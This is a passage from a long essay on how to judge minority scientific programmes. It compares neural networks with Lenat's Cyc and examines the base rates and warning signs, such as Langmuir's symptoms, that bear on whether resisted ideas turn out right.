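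Minsky and Papert's proofs applied to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A network with two layers can compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 only if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this, but thought that adding layers would lead nowhere. They called this their "intuitive judgment" and did not present it as a theorem.

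### Did one book end the research?

In the popular account, also given in IISc's article, *Perceptrons* triggered the first "AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest. Olazaran agrees that the controversy was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s, and says it reopened in the late 1980s. But in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the proofs alone did not show that researchers had to abandon the whole approach. The view that they did became official because symbolic AI was becoming an institution, with its own funding and authorities.

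The dates support him. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) describes separately how the work ended in Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and Rosenblatt's group. Widrow had turned to adaptive filters for signal processing well before 1969, and by 1966 the SRI group was building a robot that planned by symbolic reasoning. Rosenblatt did most of his work between 1957 and 1964, according to the lecture slides *Neural Networks 1900 1990*. Minsky and Papert's book, published in 1969, can't have caused any of this, though they had been making their arguments for some years by then.

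The researchers also had a technical reason to stop. An expert quoted in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* says that neural networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody in the 1960s could work out how to train several layers. Funders did not single out perceptrons, either. The Open University's *From boom to bust* notes that almost every part of AI that relied on US government money suffered massive cuts, which a proof about perceptrons cannot explain. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale, and that the tale added to the excitement around neural networks. He was hardly neutral, but the record mostly supports his complaint about the standard history.

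*Perceptrons* (1969) probably did more to keep people away from neural networks than to drive out those already working on them. It gave funders and students a respectable reason to ignore the field, and Rosenblatt, its best-known champion, died in 1971.

Olazaran's evidence doesn't fully support his general theory. Like Collins, the sociologist who studied Weber's critics, he holds that technical superiority never ends a controversy, because the controversy is what decides which side is superior. But no funding decision would have let a single-layer perceptron compute exclusive-or, and the lack of a training method for deeper networks was a real obstacle. The controversy reopened soon after researchers overcame it.

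### Backpropagation and a second decline

A unit that can output only 0 or 1 is hard to train inside a larger network, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and so doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight. Backpropagation replaces the jump between 0 and 1 with a smooth S-shaped curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that every small change in a weight has a small effect on the output. The algorithm measures the error at the output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed.

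Consider a chain with one input *x*, one hidden unit h = σ(w₁x) and one output y = σ(w₂h). If the right answer is *t* and the error is E = ½(y − t)², calculus gives

∂E/∂w₂ = (y − t) · y(1 − y) · h

∂E/∂w₁ = (y − t) · y(1 − y) · w₂ · h(1 − h) · x

Each expression gives the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases, so the algorithm moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The second expression reuses the first two factors of the first and passes them back through w₂. A computer can therefore correct all the weights in a large network with little more computation than it needs to run the network.

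Several people had worked out versions of this method earlier, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Networks trained with it could compute exclusive-or and much else, and neural networks became fashionable again.

The enthusiasm faded during the 1990s, partly because of the factor h(1 − h) in the second formula. This factor is never more than ¼, and each extra layer multiplies the correction by another one like it. After ten layers the correction shrinks to less than a millionth of its size, unless large weights make up for it, so the early layers hardly learned. Researchers could train shallow networks, but newer methods such as support vector machines did as well or better on the small data sets of the time and had tidier mathematics. By the early 2000s neural networks were a minority programme for the second time. Hinton in Toronto, Yann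 LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal were among those who carried on.

### What won in 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by hand. In its 2012 competition, programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network that had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which relied on image features designed by people.

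The network made about two fifths fewer errors than its closest rival, on a public test that neither team had designed. Researchers who had ignored neural networks adopted them, and within about two years nearly all the leading entries used them. This was vindication in the full sense, because the evidence convinced former opponents. The persistent researchers had also produced that evidence themselves, as in the ulcer case, whereas most of the evidence on continental drift came from others.

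These results vindicated the general approach of training large layered networks from examples. Backpropagation remained in use, as did LeCun's design for images, which applies the same small detector across the whole picture, but other methods were dropped. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues had revived interest in deep networks by training them one layer at a time on unlabelled data before applying backpropagation. The 2012 network skipped the layer-by-layer stage. It also replaced the S-shaped curve in its hidden layers with a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The slope of an active unit is 1, so it does not shrink the correction passed back through it during training, as the S-shaped curve did.

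The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hinton and John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The committee emphasized Hopfield's 1982 network, which stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies, and the Boltzmann machine that Hinton and others developed from it. Neither is used much in today's large systems. A funder in 1985 would have been right to back neural networks in general, but would have got far less for the money by insisting on the Boltzmann machine.

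### Lenat's hypothesis

Lenat started Cyc after two of his earlier programs had early success and then stalled. The first, the Automated Mathematician (1976), started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. It arrived at prime numbers but later stopped producing interesting results. Its successor, EURISKO, could also generate new rules of thumb and helped Lenat win a war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, but it stalled too. He told WIRED (*CYC-O*, 1994) that in about 1983 he noticed almost every branch of AI hitting "the same brick wall", a lack of common sense. One medical program of the period diagnosed measles when given a description of a rusty car with reddish spots.

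Lenat (1995) argues in *CYC* that a program needs common sense before it can learn by reading, but cannot get common sense by reading. For example, the word "pen" means an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "the pen is in the box". A reader needs to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to see this, and Lenat thought that word statistics could not replace such knowledge. He therefore planned to have people "prime the pump" by entering about a million axioms by hand. The system would then know enough to learn more through language and machine learning, beginning in the mid-1990s. Lenat wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd started in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative".

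An entry in Cyc is a statement in a logical language. In simplified form, three of them might be:

- (isa Socrates MaleHuman), which means that Socrates is a male human.
- (genls MaleHuman Human), which means that every male human is a human.
- (implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X)), which means that if anything is human, it is mortal.

Nobody has entered the fact that Socrates is mortal, but the program can infer it by working backwards from the question. Socrates is mortal if he is human (the third statement), he is human if he is a male human (the second), and he is a male human (the first). The program can print these steps to explain its answer.

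Common-sense rules have exceptions. "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false during heart surgery, so Cyc treats most assertions as true by default and attaches them to contexts. When assertions conflict, the program compares the arguments for and against. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and one general rule, that they normally don't overlap, replaced almost a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". But any gap in the rules could produce nonsense. Early on, Cyc's rules implied that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue, because bronze remains bronze when it melts and nobody had thought to enter what makes something a statue.

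### Forecasts and results

Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, *Cyc*, draws on decades of articles, talks and interviews in which Lenat said what would happen next.

| Forecast made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The team will encode 30,000 encyclopaedia articles by 1993 | By 1990 it had switched to the knowledge that articles leave out |
| 1991 | Cyc will hold about 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995 and then gain more from reading than from hand entry | It held about 1 million in 1995 |
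| 1995 | Hopes are "very high" for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years | In 2023 people were still checking every new axiom by hand |
| 2001 | Cyc will hold 100 million assertions by 2007 | It held about 30 million in 2022 |

In all, Liu counts about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and 200 million dollars. Lenat spoke in 2016 of "the doneness of Cyc", but the system had not begun to learn by itself. In his last years he hoped to combine Cyc with large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. He died on 31 August 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI*.

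Defenders point to Cyc's practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request like "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to return the right patients with the reasoning behind each choice. Banks and financial firms were also working with the company that sold Cyc technology. Lenat said the clinic's project needed only about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95 per cent of the assertions the program used to answer queries were already in Cyc. If so, much of the general knowledge was reusable, as he had predicted. His own company, Cycorp, stayed profitable and free of debt, which few small AI firms have managed for so long.

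Liu replies that Cyc's known commercial uses are ordinary expert systems and database work of the kind IBM or Oracle also sells. He also quotes Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic AI, who found in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Liu's tone is hostile in places, and Cycorp did not answer his questions, so he may have missed private successes. But if Cycorp had built a system that could learn by reading, it would have had strong reason to demonstrate it.

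Lenat was right that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, and Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agrees with him in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. But Lenat's central claim was that people had to enter a large part of this knowledge by hand before a machine could learn the rest. By the early 2020s, language models with no such foundation were resolving most ambiguities of the "pen" kind. Cyc is therefore a wasted programme as defined earlier, even though its customers got useful software from it. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource in the spirit of Cyc persists.

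### Could anyone have ranked them in 1995?

An informed observer in 1995 could not have judged the two programmes by their results in common-sense reasoning, because neither had many. No neural network of the time could reliably tell the two meanings of "pen" apart, and Lenat had at least explained why the problem was hard. Cyc also had working prototypes, including one that searched personnel records for absurdities such as employees hired before they were born.

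But the observer could have seen that neural networks were easier to test. Anyone with a workstation could run backpropagation on public data and compare the error rate with a rival method's. Networks had been reading handwritten postcodes since 1989, and by the early 1990s one played backgammon nearly as well as the best humans. Cyc had no comparable score. Lenat wrote in 1995 that most of the applications he listed were not yet under way. He answered "nobody knows" when asked how far a user would get with something simpler than Cyc.

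The observer could also have checked Lenat's schedule. The 1991 forecast was that reading would overtake hand entry once Cyc had about 10 million facts, and four years later it had a tenth of that. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring, since one good rule can replace a million poor ones. This is true, but it meant that outsiders could learn little from the most visible measure of Cyc's progress, and he had not offered a better one. Meanwhile, the promised learning had slipped from the mid-1990s to some time in the next ten years.

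On this evidence, a careful observer should have preferred neural networks as a research programme. They were easier to test, many independent groups were working on them, and they had already done useful things. Predicting that they would solve Lenat's own problem would have been much harder. Many well-informed people saw the same evidence and spent the next fifteen years on support vector machines, which was reasonable given how those methods performed.

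### Waiting for scale

Lenat and the neural network researchers could both say that their method would work once it was big enough, and for neural networks this turned out to be largely true. A reader commenting on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that neural networks could hardly have succeeded twenty years earlier. Early computers used less silicon by sending every operation through one small circuit, but special hardware for a neural network would have been unaffordable because it needs many circuits working at once. By 2012 Krizhevsky could train a network with 60 million weights in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

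Cyc grew too, but its growth depended on people. Liu finds that the number of assertions doubled roughly every six years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two. Over 24 years, that means 16 times as many assertions and about 4,000 times as many transistors. A year of an employee's time cost Cycorp about 100,000 dollars throughout, but the cost per assertion fell from about 5 dollars before 2010 to 70 cents after 2015. Liu suggests that this might be a sign that the pump was finally working, or that business rules already written down are simply easier to enter.

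Neural networks needed human labour too. The 2012 network learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures, about as many items as Cyc had axioms in 1995. But almost anyone can label a picture of a dog, while writing a Cyc axiom required a trained specialist to decide how to express it and in which context it held. The network also learned from the labels which features of an image mattered, so nobody had to describe them.

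Researchers had to scale up neural networks and also stop the corrections from shrinking as they passed back through the layers. But from the 1980s onwards, neural networks had a working learning method that could use faster computers and more data as they became available. Lenat expected Cyc to grow just as fast once it could learn by reading, but he never got that to work, and the systems that later learned from large amounts of text were neural networks.

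## Counting the cases: what the lists and surveys can show

Scientists eventually accepted continental drift, the bacterial cause of ulcers and neural networks, but not cold fusion, Weber's detections or Cyc. We can't use this ratio of three out of six to estimate how often rejected programmes succeed, because all six are famous and most programmes that fail do so unnoticed. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when the recorded cases are not typical of all cases.

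People who defend a minority programme often cite a list of great scientists whose colleagues resisted them at first. Even an accurate list only helps to show how often correct ideas met resistance. Someone judging a new programme needs to know how often resisted ideas were correct. That share can be low even if most correct ideas met resistance, because scientists may also have resisted many more ideas that were wrong.

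### From one share to the other

Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose that scientists put forward *N* challenges to the accepted views of a field. Let *r* be the share of these challenges that are right, *a* the share of the right ones that the field resists, and *b* the share of the wrong ones that it resists. The field then resists *N* × *r* × *a* right challenges and *N* × (1 − *r*) × *b* wrong ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two removes *N* and leaves

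share of resisted challenges that are right = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

A list of vindicated scientists has some bearing on *a* but none on *r* or *b*.

In an example with invented numbers, 10 out of 1,000 challenges are right. The field resists 40 per cent of the right ones, which is 4, and 95 per cent of the 990 wrong ones, which is about 940. Only 4 of the 944 resisted challenges are right, or about 0.4 per cent. That is lower than the 1 per cent among all challenges, because the field resists a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones. Its resistance is therefore evidence against an idea, though not proof.

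Suppose an outsider has a screening test that 80 per cent of right ideas pass, but only 4 per cent of wrong ones. About 3 of the 4 right ideas and 38 of the 940 wrong ones get through, so the share of right ideas rises to about 8 per cent. Right ideas pass 20 times as often as wrong ones (a likelihood ratio of 20), which improves the odds that an idea is right from 1:235 to about 1:12. This is a large gain, but most of the ideas that pass are still wrong.

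The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the invented example | Right, among resisted ideas | Right, among those that also pass the screen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 8% |
| The field resists every right idea | 1.1% | 18% |
| The field resists 70% of wrong ideas | 0.6% | 10% |
| 50 of the 1,000 challenges are right | 2.2% | 31% |
| 1 of the 1,000 challenges is right | 0.04% | 0.8% |
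| 20% of wrong ideas pass the screen | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 1% of wrong ideas pass the screen | 0.4% | 25% |

Even if historians proved that scientists at first resist every correct idea, *a* would only reach its maximum of 100 per cent, and the answer would rise from 0.4 to 1.1 per cent. The share of challenges that are right could plausibly be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20, a range that changes the answer about fiftyfold. The quality of the screen matters nearly as much. Collectors of resisted discoveries have therefore put most of their work into *a*, the number that affects the answer least.

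The assumption in this example that the screen works equally well on all ideas is optimistic. If specialists resisted an idea because it failed the same screen, an outsider learns nothing new by applying the screen again.

### Collections of resisted discoveries

The sociologist Bernard Barber published the best-known early study, *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*, in 1961. He gathered episodes of resistance, such as the neglect of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, and sorted them by cause. Scientists had resisted discoveries because of their existing theories, preferred methods or religious beliefs, or because the person making the claim had low standing. Choosing examples is a reasonable way to explain resistance, which was Barber's aim, but it cannot show how common resistance is.

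*Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) examines a better-defined group, the winners of the Nobel prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine. Campanario searched autobiographies, Nobel lectures and interviews for laureates' own accounts of resistance to their prize-winning work. He found 19 who described scepticism among their colleagues and 24 who described trouble with journal editors or referees.

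More than 500 people had won those three prizes by then, so the two groups make up roughly 4 and 5 per cent of them. The true shares must be higher, since some laureates met resistance and never wrote about it. But the accounts are only the laureates' own recollections, and early rejection makes a Nobel lecture more interesting. Campanario warns that his sample was not systematic and that the results cannot be generalised to all laureates.

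The cases also vary a great deal in seriousness, and two of the scientists, Arne Tiselius and Hans Krebs, did not have to persist against their fields. A biochemical journal turned down Tiselius's paper on separating proteins because it was too "physical", but another journal printed it and he was immediately flooded with requests for copies. When Krebs submitted his first report on the citric acid cycle in 1937, *Nature* replied that it already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks. He sent the paper to another journal, which published it within two months.

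George Beadle, who showed with Edward Tatum in 1941 that genes control chemical reactions in cells, recalled that there were still many sceptics ten years later. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health for money to test whether researchers could alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells. The reviewers thought he had almost no chance of success. He did the work anyway, and when he applied again in 1984, the same committee wrote that it was glad he had not followed its advice.

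Baruch Blumberg's case shows how a sensible referee can turn down a correct paper. Blumberg had linked a protein in the blood, the Australia antigen, to the cause of viral hepatitis. The referees objected that he was proposing one more "candidate virus" when there were already many. Blumberg agreed that researchers had often announced the cause of hepatitis before. Because those claims had failed, a referee had good reason to expect the next one to fail too, and would nearly always have been right.

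José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, collects cases for a different purpose: to show that experts still reject or ignore important discoveries, and that the same experts probably turn down good grant applications. Some of his cases involve persistence. Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s failing to win grants for work on messenger RNA, the molecule later used in Covid vaccines, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. Lynn Margulis said that about fifteen journals rejected her 1966 paper arguing that parts of complex cells descend from bacteria. Nine of the first ten grant applications that Ed Boyden wrote for expansion microscopy, a method of swelling tissue to see it better, failed.

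Campanario counts the citric acid cycle, but Ricón leaves it out because the journal lacked space and had no complaint about the paper. Ricón does include one claim that scientists still dispute, that flatworms keep memories after losing their heads. Two careful collectors can therefore count different cases, even among celebrated discoveries.

He suggests that funders look for "huge if true" results in areas where opinion has swung back and forth or where anomalies remain, and have capable outsiders examine them. He acknowledges that anyone who does this will also find ideas that scientists were right to discard, such as cold fusion and N rays, a supposed form of radiation that a French physicist announced in 1903. He does not estimate how many such ideas a funder would find for each success.

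Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero avoided part of this problem in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015) by starting with submissions instead of successes. They followed 1,008 manuscripts sent to three leading medical journals, of which 808 were eventually published. On average the editors judged well, since the papers they rejected without review later drew fewer citations than the ones they sent to referees. But the three journals rejected all 14 of the papers that were later cited most, 12 of them without review.

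The two shares differ widely in this one set of data. All 14 of the most successful papers had been rejected, but journals like these turn down more than nine in ten submissions, so the 14 made up fewer than 2 in every 100 rejections. The study cannot be used to estimate a base rate for minority programmes, however, because scientists may cite a paper that is wrong, and most of the rejected papers were probably ordinary medical research that challenged nobody.

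### Beaty's list of ridiculed discoverers

William Beaty, an American engineer, compiled a widely shared web page listing scientists who turned out to be right after colleagues had ridiculed them. Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries, mostly against short biographies and articles online.

| Scientist and idea | What Alexander found | Does the story fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Svante Arrhenius, ions in solution | His examiners had doubts, but leading chemists were eager to work with him | No |
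| Hannes Alfvén, electrified gas in space | Others ignored his ideas for about thirty years | Yes |
| John Logie Baird, television | Witnesses were amazed, and any disbelief was gone within a year | No |
| Robert Bakker, warm-blooded dinosaurs | He learned the idea from his professor and belonged to an existing minority | No |
| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, the transistor | Beaty had already admitted a mistake | No |
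| J Harlen Bretz, giant Ice Age floods | The story is basically right | Yes |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, collapsing stars | Arthur Eddington attacked the theory, but Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli quietly supported it | Half |
| Ernst Chladni, meteorites from space | He met scorn for a few years and wide agreement within ten | Half |
| Francis Crick and James Watson, the structure of DNA | Beaty conceded that nobody had ridiculed them | No |
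| Christian Doppler, the Doppler effect | Another scientist confirmed it in 1845, and Doppler died highly respected | No |

Alexander counted two full cases and two half cases, or about a third of the ten. Most of the others had faced doubt only briefly, or had belonged to a sizeable minority and kept their colleagues' respect. He guessed that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

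Ten entries are too few for a precise figure, since a score of 3 out of 10 is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. A third of Alexander's total also comes from the two half-points, and a short biography may leave out years of hostility. Alexander admitted the deeper problem that a defender of scientific consensus can explain away any counterexample. If scientists in a field were wrong and later changed their minds, the defender can say that science corrected itself.

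The audit measures how accurate Beaty's list is. It doesn't measure how often fields resist correct ideas, because Beaty looked only for scientists who had met resistance. It is even less able to show how often resisted ideas are correct. Beaty did not claim that ridicule is a good sign. He wrote on the same page that at least 99 per cent of revolutionary announcements from the fringes of science are as bogus as they seem, but argued that scientists should not dismiss the remainder without looking. The 99 per cent figure is an impression, not a count, though it comes from someone very sympathetic to the fringe.

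### Counting the fields that were wrong

Alexander has also tried to count from the other side, by asking how often a whole scientific field gets something important wrong. In Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?* he set four conditions for a failure:

- It happened after 1900.
- It concerned one of the basic theories of a field.
- Scientists refused to listen to a well-known correct alternative that a large group, mostly outside the establishment, was promoting for roughly the right reasons.
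- Everybody now agrees that the field was wrong.

He could think of three: Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that the Soviet government imposed on its biologists; Freudian psychoanalysis; and behaviourism, the school of psychology that in its strongest form denied the existence of thoughts and emotions. He then supposed that about fifty fields are of similar importance, each with room for about five such theories in a century. Three failures out of 250 is 1.2 per cent. He added three more that he suspected but would not name, and another three suspected failures that he might have missed, which brought the figure to 3.6 per cent.

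Alexander's estimate at least has a denominator, although he made it up. His numerator depends on which cases he remembered. One commenter pointed out that two of the three failures come from a field that Alexander, a psychiatrist, knows well, and that the third is exceptionally well publicised. His conditions also exclude continental drift and the bacterial cause of ulcers, because neither Wegener nor Marshall had a large movement outside science behind him. The count therefore misses dissenters who persist within a field or at its edge.

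Even an accurate count of failed theories would not give a dissenter's odds of being right, because a theory usually has several rejected rivals that contradict one another. If each of the 250 theories had ten rivals, there would be 2,500 rejected rivals. If three to nine of the theories failed, and each of those had one correct rival, about 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of the rivals would be right. The figure of ten is invented, but any number above one makes the dissenter's odds worse than the field's failure rate.

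### Sulloway's twenty-eight revolutions

A data set that included defeated ideas would be more useful than any list of winners. Frank Sulloway, a historian of science, assembled the largest one for his book *Born to Rebel*. It covers 3,890 scientists who took part in 28 scientific revolutions, as well as people involved in political and religious upheavals, according to The New Yorker's *The Birth of an Idea* (1996). Sulloway defined "revolution" broadly enough to include eugenics and phrenology, the belief that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character.

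Sulloway argued that people with older siblings are more likely to support new ideas. By his figures, these "laterborns" were five times as likely as firstborns to accept the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun during the theory's first decades, and 4.4 times as likely to support Darwin after he published *On the Origin of Species*. They were also nine times as likely to champion phrenology. Times Higher Education's review, *Why your youngest are truly revolting*, notes the same pattern in support for the circulation of the blood.

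If the figures are right, the readiness to break with accepted opinion drew people to a false theory at least as strongly as to true ones. Sulloway accepted this in an interview, Skeptic's *Rebel with a Cause*. He agreed that laterborns would have been useful in 1858, just before Darwin published, but said that in 1799 they would probably have endorsed phrenology and been "dead wrong". He concluded that nobody should select people for this trait without knowing which ideas are coming. Knowing that a scientist is a natural rebel may help predict whether they will join a challenge, but not whether the challenge is right.

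However, nobody can calculate a success rate from the 28 revolutions. They averaged about 139 recorded participants, and each was large enough to divide a scientific community, so the data could not have included an idea with one stubborn supporter and no audience.

Several critics have also challenged Sulloway's reliability. The dispute, which the Californian newspaper East Bay Express reported, centred on a 1983 book by the Swiss researchers Cécile Ernst and Jules Angst, who reviewed earlier studies and found that birth order made no significant difference to personality. Sulloway reanalysed the same studies and reached the opposite conclusion. Frederic Townsend, a lawyer and commodities trader, and Judith Harris, who had written a rival book on child development, both tried and failed to reproduce his result. John Modell of Brown University wrote in *Science* that he could not "even come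 near" it.

Sulloway replied that all three had relied on the Swiss authors' summaries instead of the original studies, and had left out steps of his analysis. Lynn Gale, a Stanford statistician who checked some of his data, defended him. Sulloway told Townsend that he had no duty to share his research with "unqualified individuals", though he later posted much of his data online. When the journal *Politics and the Life Sciences* accepted Townsend's critique, Sulloway threatened to sue. The journal's editorial, *Science, Sulloway, and Birth Order* (2016), lists legal threats, accusations of misconduct and a delay of almost five years. Marginal Revolution covered the dispute in *Born to Sue?* (2004), when the issue appeared, and stressed that the critics had used the data and methods Sulloway said he had used.

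That failure concerns the personality studies, not the scientific controversies, so it does not show that Sulloway miscounted the Copernicans or the phrenologists. He also says that the ratings for the historical material came from 108 historians with no stake in his theory. But someone still had to decide which events counted as revolutions and which side was radical, and Townsend complained that Sulloway found ways to make even firstborn revolutionaries support the theory. Given such doubts about one of the book's main analyses, the figures for phrenology and Copernicus are suggestive at best until an independent researcher reconstructs them.

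### Failures without records and successes without credit

Two gaps bias every attempt to count, in opposite directions. The first is unrecorded failures, which make persistence look more successful than it is. Physicists remember cold fusion because it failed in public, but a chemist who spent fifteen years on a private theory of catalysis, published four papers that nobody cited and then retired would leave almost nothing for a historian to find.

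The second gap consists of correct ideas that nobody has ever accepted. John Lykoudis's view of ulcers would be among them if Marshall and Warren had not found the bacterium independently. Ricón describes two similar cases from Britain. In 1820 John Herapath submitted an account of gases as particles in motion to the Royal Society, but he withdrew it after strong opposition. Another journal published it, and it attracted little notice for about thirty-five years. In 1845 John Waterston sent the society his own version, which the society suppressed. Historians rank both men as pioneers because better-known physicists revived the theory. If nobody had revived it, the two would look like any other failures.

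Another invented example shows how the gaps combine. Suppose specialists reject 1,000 programmes, of which 10 are right, and the field later accepts only 5 of those 10. Historians record all 5 vindications and one in twenty of the other 995 programmes, or about 50. Someone working from these records would calculate a success rate of 9 per cent (5 of 55), but the field vindicated only 0.5 per cent of the rejected programmes, and 1 per cent were right.

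The first gap is probably much larger than the second, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right and another scientist may rediscover a correct idea. But the evidence for this is weak, because cases of both kinds are missing from the record. Some recorded cases, such as Weber's, are also hard to classify, and in a list of ten names, counting one as a success, a failure or a half affects the result.

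### Choosing the reference class

The estimate also depends on which claims are counted. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 of all claims from the fringes of science is right. If right claims are ten times as likely as wrong ones to come from trained specialists in the relevant field, about 1 per cent of the specialists' claims are right. If the specialists' right claims are also five times as likely as their wrong ones to be backed by published data that others can check, the share rises to about 5 per cent among their claims with such data.

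Each step is reasonable, and together they raise the estimate fiftyfold, but the multipliers are guesses. The second multiplier is also probably smaller than it looks, because specialists publish data more often than amateurs whether they are right or wrong. Fleischmann, Pons and Weber would all belong to the narrowest class. That class also excludes some people who proved right, such as Wegener, who had not trained in geology.

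Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* argues that complete reversals are rare outside two situations. One is a young field with few researchers, whose instruments have only just become good enough to test its first beliefs. Michelson and Morley looked for the ether in 1887, only 13 years after Britain's first specialised physics society was founded. The other is a question that strongly interests politicians or the public, so that official bodies commit to an answer too early. In 2020 the World Health Organization insisted that Covid did not spread through the air, and it did not plainly accept that the virus could do so until the end of 2021.

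According to the magazine, as a field matures, researchers test its foundations and it absorbs people with minority opinions, so a change of view seldom looks like a reversal. The magazine's last example of a sweeping reversal in particle physics is from 1956. Physicists had assumed that nature treats left and right alike, but two of them noticed that nobody had checked this for the force behind radioactive decay. A dissenter in a young field may therefore have better odds than one who attacks a result that thousands of people have tested. The magazine gives examples but no count, so its evidence suggests that the odds are better but not by how much.

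Narrowing the class also makes the estimated success rate less precise. There may be only twenty past cases that closely resemble the new programme. If one of the twenty succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. A class of thousands would have a small sampling error, but most of its members would have little in common with the programme.

No defensible number exists for how often rejected ideas turn out to be right. For the whole fringe, the best available figure is Beaty's guess of 1 per cent at most. For trained specialists with published data, the known cases show only that some succeed and some fail, so an estimate of 2 per cent or 15 per cent would be a judgement. It is reasonable to expect most such programmes to fail, because many fields have far more rejected theories than correct ones, but nobody has measured the ratio.

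Someone could measure it, at least in part. Campanario suggests studying the archives of journals that rejected future laureates, but that would again begin with the winners. A more useful study would take every application that one funder rejected in, say, 1990, have specialists mark the ones that challenged an accepted view, and find out what became of each. This would include the failures, though it would still miss people who never applied and correct ideas that nobody has yet confirmed.

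## Signs that could be read before the outcome

Without a reliable base rate, anyone judging a minority programme has to examine the programme itself more closely. Scientists and philosophers have proposed several signs that should separate promising programmes from hopeless ones. Bauer, in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct*, reasonably requires that a sign work while the research is going on, without hindsight. Wegener's contemporaries could have used a good sign to recognise that his ideas deserved attention.

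We can roughly check the proposed signs by looking at each case only up to a date before later events settled it. The dates below are 1930 and 1956 for continental drift, 1984 for ulcers, the end of 1989 for cold fusion, 1973 for Weber, and 1995 for neural networks and Cyc.

### Langmuir's symptoms

In December 1953 the chemist Irving Langmuir gave a talk at General Electric's research laboratory on "the science of things that aren't so". He never published it, and the text of Langmuir (1968), *Pathological Science*, is a colleague's transcript of a poor recording. Langmuir wanted to know how honest scientists fool themselves, and he listed six symptoms:

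1. The size of the effect hardly depends on the strength of its supposed cause.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or appears only after a great many measurements.
3. The researchers claim great accuracy.
4. Their theory is fantastic and contrary to experience.
5. They meet criticism with excuses invented on the spot.
6. The share of supporters rises to about half and then dwindles to almost nothing.

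One of Langmuir's examples came from Columbia University, where a researcher named Barnes counted faint flashes on a screen in a dark room. Barnes believed that the count jumped at certain exact voltages, which his assistant set to a hundredth of a volt. Langmuir quietly told the assistant to apply the wrong voltage while pretending to adjust it carefully, and from then on the counts were unrelated to the voltage. Barnes immediately suggested gas in the tube as an explanation.

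Physicists could have applied Langmuir's list to cold fusion in 1989, because *Physics Today* printed his talk that October (Langmuir and Hall 1989, *Pathological Science*). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Pathological Science* describes cold fusion as a modern equivalent of N rays, but cold fusion fits the list only partly. Its defenders had an explanation for every failure, and their theory contradicted much of nuclear physics. However, the effect Fleischmann and Pons claimed, more heat than the electrical power they put in, was not at the edge of detection.

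Good science can show the same symptoms. Bauer points out that they fit the discovery of prions, the infectious proteins for which Stanley Prusiner won a Nobel Prize. Particle physicists use computers to extract faint signals from background noise, and the makers of atomic clocks rightly claim extraordinary accuracy. The sixth symptom doesn't help predict the outcome, because a false idea can gain supporters, as a true one can, until its support starts to decline.

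Bauer also reports that a 1985 version of the talk added gravitational-wave detection to the examples. The addition was fair to Weber's results, but LIGO detected the waves thirty years later. A list of symptoms can show that a particular experiment is suspect, but not that the thing it was meant to detect is absent.

### New predictions or later excuses

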